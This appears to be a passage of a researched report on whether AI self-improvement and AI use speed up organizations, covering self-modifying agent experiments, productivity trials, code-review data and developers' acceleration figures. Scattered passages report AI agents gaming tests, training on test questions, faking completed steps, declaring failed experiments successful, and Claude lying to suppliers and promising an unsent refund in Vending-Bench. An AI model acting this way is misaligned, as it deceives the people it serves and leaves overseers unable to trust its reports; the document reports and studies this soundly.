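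Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a sample of Polyglot tasks, which is why the full system scores higher than 30.7 per cent.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 40% | 30% |
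| Keeps only the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

In one version, the starting agent wrote every change, so the program making the changes never improved, though the changes could still build on one another. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference roughly measures the benefit of better agents also being better at rewriting agents. It may overstate that benefit, because the full run cost about twice as much as a run with a part removed.

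The archive of older versions mattered even more. Without it, every later version inherited each bad change, and the system gained only 3 points. In the line of agents that led to the best one, scores twice fell below the parent's before rising above all earlier results. Ordinary organizations often have to go through a similar drop in performance before a reform helps, but the drop was less risky for the program because it still had its older versions.

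The improvements carried over unevenly to other models and benchmarks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that the run hadn't used, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, against 19 per cent for the starting agent. It also doubled the score on Polyglot, a benchmark that wasn't used in its evolution. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot barely helped other models, raising one from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and another from 35.6 to 36.8. Some of its changes probably made up for weaknesses of the model it had evolved with.

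### Did the programs get better at improving?

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents, tested agents or came up with proposals. It also relied on the fact that rewriting an agent is a programming task, so that getting better at programming could help it improve itself, whereas getting better at writing poetry would not help a system edit its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure editable as well. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that rewrites both parts. Their system matched the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains in coding and outperformed earlier systems at reviewing papers and designing the reward rules that train robots.

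In the most informative test, the researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and had them produce agents for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They were still good at producing better agents, and nearly all of this advantage came from the part that does the rewriting, which had acquired, among other things, a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked. So a program can get better at improving, and some of that skill carries over to another subject. The researchers do not claim that improvement accelerated, because the model, the tasks and the tests stayed fixed.

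A high score can also be a poor guide to an agent's potential. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors surveyed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses which agents to build on by how well their descendants perform. A company could apply the same idea by promoting managers whose former staff went on to do well.

The most direct attempt to measure acceleration is *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Weco AI, a company that makes research agents. It describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent whose job is to improve other programs. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people spent two years developing, scored 0.749. The new agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks,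 including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the run.

Successful rewrites did not come faster as the agent improved. The system accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and none in the last 14 steps. Later versions weren't always better either, since the agent from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks. However, we wouldn't expect this run to accelerate, because Weco's production agent wrote all the rewrites, rather than the agent being improved.

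Srikanth and colleagues therefore added an "ignition test". They started six new runs from the step-47 agent. That agent wrote the rewrites in three runs, and the production agent wrote them in the other three. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The step-47 agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to tell. Both averages are also close to where the original run ended, so there may have been little left to gain on these tasks with that model. A benchmark with more room for improvement would make a better test.

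### Why the gains level off

The pattern is clearer in *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave five leading models 24 hours, four graphics chips and a small language model not yet trained to follow instructions, and told them to turn it into a useful agent. They could retrain the small model, rewrite its harness, or both. GPT-6 Astra raised the small model's average score from about 1 per cent to 31 per cent, not far below the 37 per cent that the developer's own instruction-trained version scored in a good harness. Claude Opus 5 reached 24 per cent, and the other three reached 12 per cent or less.

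The first version that a model submitted for testing typically delivered about three quarters of its total gain. The first step was the largest in 25 of the 28 successful runs that Xiao and colleagues reviewed. A large first step is expected when the starting score is near zero, but later steps were small even in runs that finished well short of the developer's version. Xiao and colleagues conclude that current models can make a strong first improvement but can't yet use what they learn from the improved system to make the next. The benchmark measures how well the five models improve another AI system, and the models themselves don't get better in the process.

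One explanation is that a program runs out of changes it can make. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off whenever the set of changes available to the program stays the same, and can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. Similarly, even a clever cook with a fixed set of ingredients will eventually find the best dish they allow. The paper finds that coding by AI agents does level off, both on a benchmark and in real use. But human programmers' work levelled off in the same way before they had AI tools, so the data can't show that a fixed set of changes is the cause.

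Levelling off in these experiments is weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks, because most of them hold the language model fixed. Training a new model is expensive, but an AI developer can replace its model every few months, which makes new changes possible. The experiments therefore cover only one loop inside a larger one that includes replacing the model, and they can't measure how strong the larger loop is.

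### Someone has to write the test

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a similar loop to improve other programs instead of itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a language model that alters the better programs in a population and an evaluator, usually written by the user, that scores the results. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve's uses include scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes most of the time in training a language model.

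AlphaEvolve's discoveries feed back into AlphaEvolve only when they help build the model it runs on. Google DeepMind reported one such case, where faster matrix code cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent. This feedback loop is weak, because training a model 1 per cent faster does very little to bring forward the next discovery.

People still have to tell AlphaEvolve what to look for. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a workflow for encrypted computing that begins with a programmer supplying instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Preparing these can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that specialists spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Because the search had become fast, deciding what counted as a good answer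 became the bottleneck.

The method was also easy to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system from later that year, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. That fits Robin Hanson's view that a firm with self-improving tools would struggle to stay far ahead of everyone else.

Even with a carefully written test, a self-modifying program can keep a change that scored well only by luck. Suppose it tries 100 changes that make no difference, and its score varies by about 1 point from one test to the next. The best of the 100 will look about 2.5 points better than the original, and if the program keeps the highest-scoring version, it will record a false improvement. Researchers can catch this by testing that version again on new tasks.

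Agents that raise the score without doing the job are harder to catch. The online overview *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes agents that were supposed to train a model but trained it on the test questions, or submitted a model that someone else had already tuned. According to the overview, such cheating becomes more common and more subtle as models get stronger. Xiao and colleagues had to audit every run for cheating before they could trust the scores.

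Self-improvement doesn't always make agents more likely to game tests. In the AIDE² experiment, Srikanth and colleagues checked 38 cases in which an agent could make a piece of code look faster on a narrow test than it was in use. The starting agent gamed the test in 55 per cent of cases and the final agent in 32 per cent. The decline is encouraging, and the researchers hadn't selected for it, but they had graded agents on results the agents couldn't see, which removes much of the reward for gaming. Weco's production agent gamed the test in 39 per cent of cases, only about three cases more than the final agent.

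### Agents as researchers

An AI developer deciding whether to hire another researcher or buy more agent time needs to compare what each achieves for the same money. METR (2026) proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to estimate that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, to cut the time by each further 1 per cent. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026.

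GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1's apparent progress disappeared when METR retested their programs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent. At the human rate, spending $10,000 would have produced a speed-up of about 4 per cent. The contest's maintainer thought only 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's was fit to adopt, because some of the changes were too closely tuned to the contest's finishing line.

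The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labour. If 1 per cent costs $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The agents' own costs were also inflated, because METR gave them constant access to 32 graphics chips and they ran many wasteful experiments. METR thinks a more economical setup would cut the cost without adding much to the total speed-up.

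An agent may beat a person for the first $1,000 of spending, but a second copy will double the gain only if there is enough work left that the agent can do. METR compares research to picking apples, where a short picker quickly clears the low branches and leaves nothing for a second picker of the same height. The agents mostly adjusted existing settings, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants this way. People more often contributed changes that would also help other models.

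There seems to be more of that work in code that people have optimized less. The overview of self-improvement also covers autoresearch, a project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly changed his training code and kept what helped. It kept 20 of about 700 attempts, which together cut the training time by 11 per cent. The two results aren't directly comparable, but people had already made the contest's code more than 20 times as fast, so it probably had fewer easy gains left.

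Results on both problems could be measured by timing. Much of research has no such measure, and agents do worse there. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, asked a set of agents to take four ideas from the first hypothesis to a finished paper. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at a conference for AI authors, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions. In one failed attempt, training was slow, so the agent replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler one. Agents also declared success after experiments that had plainly failed, and forgot decisions from earlier in the project.

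Those agents used models from 2025, and newer models make fewer engineering mistakes. But Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Their agents did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished papers, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the results. Two case studies are too few to tell how often this would happen. Still, in an organization that used such agents, experiments would soon be produced faster than the few people able to judge them could review them.

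### Companies with AI staff

Agents in an organization made entirely of software would also have to deal with customers, suppliers and colleagues. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 175 tasks in programming, finance, personnel and management at a simulated software firm, which had its own websites, files and chat system. Language models played the colleagues. The best agent in the original study finished 24 per cent of the tasks without help. One agent couldn't find the person it needed to ask on the chat system, so it gave another user that person's name. The score is long out of date, but the error is a useful example of an agent appearing to complete a step without actually doing it.

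*Vending-Bench*, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, tests whether an agent can keep a simple business going for months. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once, but its worst run finished below $500. When agents failed, they typically assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then drifted further from the job.

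A later version of the test runs for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the $500 into about $8,000, compared with about $5,000 for the previous model. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make more than $60,000. Claude also lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have missed this, just as a self-improving program's score may not show how the program earned it.

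Real customers are harder for AI agents to handle. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. Staff talked the model into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and the shop lost money. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, most of the losses stopped after the shop got newer models, better records of what each item had cost, and a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

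Anthropic also added more agents. One that designed and ordered custom merchandise did well. Another, a "chief executive" meant to keep the shopkeeper disciplined, approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper, so it was probably inclined to make the same mistakes. Dividing up the work helped, but having one copy supervise another did little, and the checking rule was more useful than the chief executive. The shop's customers were employees of an AI company, and many of them tried to trick it, so an ordinary shop might have done better.

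### Which digital advantages have passed a test

| Digital advantage | What experiments have shown | What people still only argue for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing changes and restoring old versions | An archive let a program recover from bad changes and pass through dips | That it works as well for a business with real customers |
| Copying what works | Improved code often helps other models and other tasks | That twice as many agents do twice as much research |
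| Keeping what one run learns | Better ways of improving carried over to a new subject | That thousands of working copies can pool their experience every day |
| Self-modification | Programs raise their own scores and can get better at improving | That each round makes the next one larger |
| Staff without careers or wages | Agents can run a small shop, with good rules and records | That such firms have fewer internal conflicts or better judgement |

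The best-supported advantage is the ability to test a change and undo it, which is also the one human organizations lack most. This is easy only when a computer can do the testing. A vending simulation can restart from the same $500 repeatedly, but the AI agent in Project Vend couldn't take back a discount once a customer had paid.

Self-sustaining acceleration has had little chance to appear in these experiments. The software experiments ran for about a hundred rounds at most, with a fixed model, and the companies run by agents had no process for redesigning themselves. A more direct test would let a simulated company rewrite its own roles, rules and software, then have each new version carry out the next redesign. If later versions found larger improvements on the same budget, and those improvements held up in simulations not used to develop them, that would be the first good evidence that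 an organization made of software can accelerate its own improvement.

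## Ordinary firms that use AI

Most firms use AI to help their staff finish particular tasks sooner, not to redesign the firm. This could still make the whole firm improve faster if it uses the saved time partly to produce more or better output and partly to find better methods. Researchers have measured the effect on tasks much more often than the effect on firms.

### Help for customer-support staff

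In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant for customer-support staff. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who were still waiting. Staff with the assistant resolved about 14 per cent more problems per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An early version of the study covered 5,179 workers, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), and newer and less skilled workers gained the most.

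The assistant seems to have spread the best workers' habits to everyone else, much as the structured meetings did at the sales firm, so its gains probably have the same limit.

Faster or friendlier service doesn't always solve the customer's problem. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which AI improved conversations between staff and customers but did not help staff resolve problems better. The AI also disrupted the work of the best-performing staff.

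### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial for METR with 16 programmers. The programmers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and each listed real tasks from their project. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI.

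In one trial, programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The sample was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers knew their projects unusually well and used tools from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' work now.

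METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect, and METR thinks they are probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

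A trial of AI can miss most of the benefit if participants hold back a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. The whole list takes 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64 per cent. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no saving.

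In a METR (2026) survey conducted between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers gave much higher estimates of AI's effect on their work. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate for the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on how the question was worded.

AI can increase the speed of work more than its value, because people take on different tasks when those tasks take less time. For example, a researcher might spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on analysis, where AI doesn't help, and 10 hours using AI to build charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher is three times as fast. But nobody would have spent 90 hours on those charts. If they are worth as much as 20 hours of analysis, the week's work is worth 50 hours of analysis instead of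 40, a gain of 25 per cent.

This doesn't explain the error in the first trial, where the programmers had set their tasks in advance. They misjudged how much AI changed the time they took by about 40 percentage points. The survey also has a selection problem, in the opposite direction from the second trial's. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and people who like AI may have been more willing to answer. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

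AI probably made technical workers more productive by early 2026, but neither the trial nor the survey can show by how much. A manager who asks staff whether AI has sped them up will get a less reliable answer than a trial would give.

### Twice as many changes to review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

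The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise came from causes that affected everyone at the company, regardless of AI. The study therefore compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By this method, AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46. Other methods gave smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero.

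Developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The study does not measure what the additional code was worth.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives roughly the following figures for every 100 pull requests at the start.

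| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so AI sped up the writing of code but not this kind of careful reading. To keep going, the company in effect dropped much of that reading, by approving more changes without comment and by giving reviews to AI. AI checked 19 per cent of pull requests at first and 84 per cent by the end.

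Whether that was a good decision depends on how many mistakes the old reviews had been catching. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a crude measure of quality, and badly organized code may cause trouble only years later. Reviews also teach colleagues how the code works, and a firm could lose that benefit without seeing any fault in the code.

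Other data on quality are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Individual output had risen by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster.

Code review has declined more in some places than in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People there kept reviewing about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on both kinds. In open-source projects, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), nobody else reviewed or commented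 on 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI.

### From written code to released software

Merged code still has to become something that people use. Programmers have told the economist Mert Demirer that AI does in minutes what used to take them a day, according to MIT Sloan. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, to find out how much of this speed reaches the finished product. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because current developers who don't appear to use AI might be using it privately.

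The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, supervised agents edit files while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents take a whole task and return a pull request. Together they raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, projects per developer by 50 per cent, and releases (finished versions that others can install) by 30 per cent.

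The first two columns below show the separate effects of autocomplete and supervised agents about six months after adoption. The last column shows the study's modeled result for a hypothetical tool that supplies unlimited code but helps with nothing else.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unlimited code, in the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | no limit |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +59% |
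| Commits | +36% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +9% |

In the model, each stage combines what it receives from the stage before with further effort, such as checking and deciding. If the earlier stage produces *G* times as much and the effort stays the same, the next stage produces

(0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

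times as much. Demirer and colleagues chose the numbers to fit the results for autocomplete. The −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for effort at the next stage.

As *G* grows without limit, the first term disappears and the result approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Applying the formula four more times gives a gain of about 9 per cent in releases. Autocomplete had already raised releases by about that much, so even unlimited code would have added almost nothing. The job with ten sequential steps has the same kind of limit, except that here each later stage reduces the gain further.

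Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized. It also keeps people's effort at each stage fixed, although a programmer who saves time writing code could spend more time on review. Supervised agents exceed the model's limit because they also help with later stages, for instance by summarizing changes for a reviewer. The bottleneck can therefore move to a later stage as the tools improve.

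The estimates for commits may be somewhat too high, because developers often adopt a new tool just as a busy period begins. Commits also rose by 23 per cent after developers adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, but the timing of adoption could account for a small part of the 109 per cent rise with supervised agents.

Releasing more software doesn't mean people use more of it. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Releases of new apps have increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps never attracts even a modest audience. The additional apps may be worse, or users may need longer to discover them. People also have limited time for apps, so a good new app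 can succeed mainly by replacing an old one.

### Better habits or better models?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the benefit of AI kept growing. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12 per cent when the developer first used AI, but the total effect reached 1.5 times after three months and 2 times after nine. If developers were learning to use the tools and reorganizing their work around them, the company was improving itself. But AI companies also released better models during those months, which would be an outside input.

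He and colleagues favour accumulated use as the explanation but couldn't separate its effect from that of the new models, because AI use was increasing across the company when each model was released. When they tested for the effect of an imaginary release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

Demirer and colleagues have better evidence, which suggests that the gains came more from better models than from practice. They looked only at people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its first three weeks. The benefit to these users shrank and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model hardly changed for the rest of 2022, showed no similar growth. If practice were the main cause, their gains should have grown too, though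 agents may take more practice than autocomplete.

If better models are the main cause, the company is in the same position as the bank that rents its model. Each new model gives it a one-time jump in performance, and a series of these jumps looks like steady growth over a long period. Its competitors can usually rent the same models.

### What executives see

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives about AI's effects on their own firms. Nearly 6,000 took part in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, according to the trade publication People Matters. More than 90 per cent reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89 per cent reported none on labour productivity. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the following three years.

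Several observers have compared this to the early decades of office computing. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and *Fortune* describes the survey's findings as history repeating itself.

However, much of the contrast with the task studies may arise because AI speeds up only a small part of a firm's work. Suppose support staff make up a tenth of a firm's workforce, and AI lets them resolve 14 per cent more problems an hour. The firm could then do the same work with about 1.2 per cent fewer hours. An executive at a firm whose sales rise or fall by several per cent a year would hardly notice the difference. Executives also have to estimate what would have happened without AI, which programmers do badly even for their own tasks.

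The executives surveyed for the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so most of the three years they looked back on came before capable coding agents. More than two thirds of them used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The survey is good evidence that AI had not transformed most firms by the start of 2026, but weak evidence about small gains or about firms that use AI for most of their work.

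Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found substantial differences between firms. Larger companies expected to cut staff because of AI, but there was little sign of a near-term fall in total employment. An average for all firms can therefore hide large changes at a few of them.

### The productivity J-curve

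Measured productivity can fall even while a firm is making good use of a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a technology such as electricity or AI also has to train its staff, redesign its processes and clean up its data. This work has lasting value, but accountants rarely record it as an investment. Productivity statistics therefore include the hours spent on it but not what those hours produced.

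In the invented example below, a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work for three years, and the redesign gradually makes the other 90 more productive. The last column also includes the redesign as output, valued at $100,000 a year for each person working on it.

| Year | Workers on the redesign | Productivity gain on ordinary work | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, redesign included |
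|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | – | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | none | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 5% | $94,500 | $104,500 |
| 3 | 10 | 12% | $100,800 | $110,800 |
| 4 | 0 | 20% | $120,000 | $120,000 |

Measured productivity drops by 10 per cent and takes until year 3 to recover, so its chart looks like a tilted J. It then rises by 19 per cent in a single year, although the more complete measure rises by only 8 per cent. The firm made one improvement, which arrived gradually, but someone who looked only at the official figures would think that it was failing in year 1 and suddenly improved in year 4.

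Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied American manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. They found that factories that adopted AI for industrial uses became less productive and less profitable at first. Surviving factories that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster, but counting only the survivors makes early adoption look safer than it was.

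The losses were largest at older businesses. About a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. Better accounting would not remove this part of the loss. The AI in these factories was mostly different from today's language models, so the dip may be shorter or longer with those models.

### A delay, or a bottleneck that has moved

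One of the two main explanations for the gap between faster tasks and unchanged firms is that the gains are still coming, as they were in the forty years before most factories had reorganized around electric motors. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who has warned firms against automating in a rush, wrote in *Fortune* that productivity gains from any technology require organizational adjustment, complementary investments and better skills. The results from the software company's code fit this explanation. AI raised output by 44 per cent in collections of code that the company had started since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Old code may be harder to adapt to the new tools, much as old buildings were hard to adapt to electric motors. But the newer code also used more modern technology, which might explain some of the difference.

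The other reading is that the bottleneck has moved to work that AI has not sped up, such as reviewing changes, deciding what to build and finding customers. Waiting would then achieve little unless the firm or its AI tools also improved that work. The number of careful reviews per person stayed flat, releases rose only slightly and the use of new apps did not rise, all of which support this reading.

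In software, the evidence for a moved bottleneck is stronger, because researchers can see the gains shrink from one stage to the next. In the rest of the economy, a delay is at least as plausible, since executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week can't have reorganized much around it. Both can also be true of the same firm. For example, a company may need two years to work out how to review AI's output, and that bottleneck would delay its gains until then.

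The two readings lead to different predictions, which firms could test with data that many of them already have.

| What to measure | If the gains are only delayed | If the bottleneck has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Releases and sales per worker while the AI model stays the same | Keep rising as staff adapt | Soon level off |
| Time that finished work waits for review or approval | Shrinks with experience | Stays long or grows |
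| Hours spent on training and redesign | Firms that spend more gain more later | Makes little difference unless it speeds up the slow step |
| Extra reviewers for randomly chosen teams | Little immediate change | More releases within weeks |

The first comparison is difficult because developers replace their models often. A firm could keep some teams on an older model for a year, but those teams would probably object, as METR's programmers objected to working without AI. The experiment with extra reviewers is easier, and the firm would find it useful whatever the result, since reviewers cost money and managers need to know whether more of them would help.

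Demand needs a separate test, because a firm can release twice as much and sell no more than before. One test is to compare firms that have long customer waiting lists with similar firms that don't. If demand is the limit, AI should quickly raise sales at the firms with waiting lists, while the others use it mainly to cut hours or staff.

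## AI developers: organizations whose product can improve them

Anthropic and OpenAI come closer than any other existing organizations to having a product that speeds up its own improvement. Most firms that use AI depend on someone else to improve it, while these two use their own models to help develop the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and look for faults in training runs, and their successors can then do those jobs better.

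Nearly all the evidence comes from the developers, who have reasons both to overstate and to understate their speed-up. Fast progress attracts investors, and in November 2026 Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Alarming figures also support the two companies' calls for more public oversight. But Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which gives the company a reason to report a smaller speed-up.

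### What the companies counted

Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* is the source for the share of research that Claude leads.

| Measure | Figure | Who measured it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic | Who decided what to write |
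| Lines merged per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | What the lines are worth |
| Speed-up of a small model's training code | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | Anthropic | How much room real training code has left |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | How much time this saves |
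| Agents' working time per hour of human work | Under 1 hour before June 2026, 3.1 hours in mid-August | OpenAI | What the agents achieved |
| Successful 4-to-8-hour tasks that needed human help | Over half in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI, with an AI classifier | Tasks with an unclear outcome |

The 80 per cent figure covers only code that Anthropic merged into production. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. If an engineer asks Claude for a function, rejects two versions and accepts the third, Claude has written all the merged code, but the engineer has still spent time on it.

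Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the rise still implies a large gain. Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and half on work that every piece of code needs, such as planning it and reading the results. If coding became instant, the researcher could do at most twice as much of both. Faster coding alone therefore couldn't produce an eightfold rise unless each piece of code also needed less of the other work.

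Economists often assume that extra code can partly replace other work, and write

research output = code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*)

where *s* is coding's share of the job. With the other work unchanged, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output if coding is half of the job, and twice the output if it is a third. Kwa concluded from several standard models that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, provided that each line is worth as much as before. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

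The extra lines are probably worth less than the old ones. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic cites them as work that would not have happened otherwise, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. A reply to Kwa's note describes a similar effect in product development, where a team can now test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

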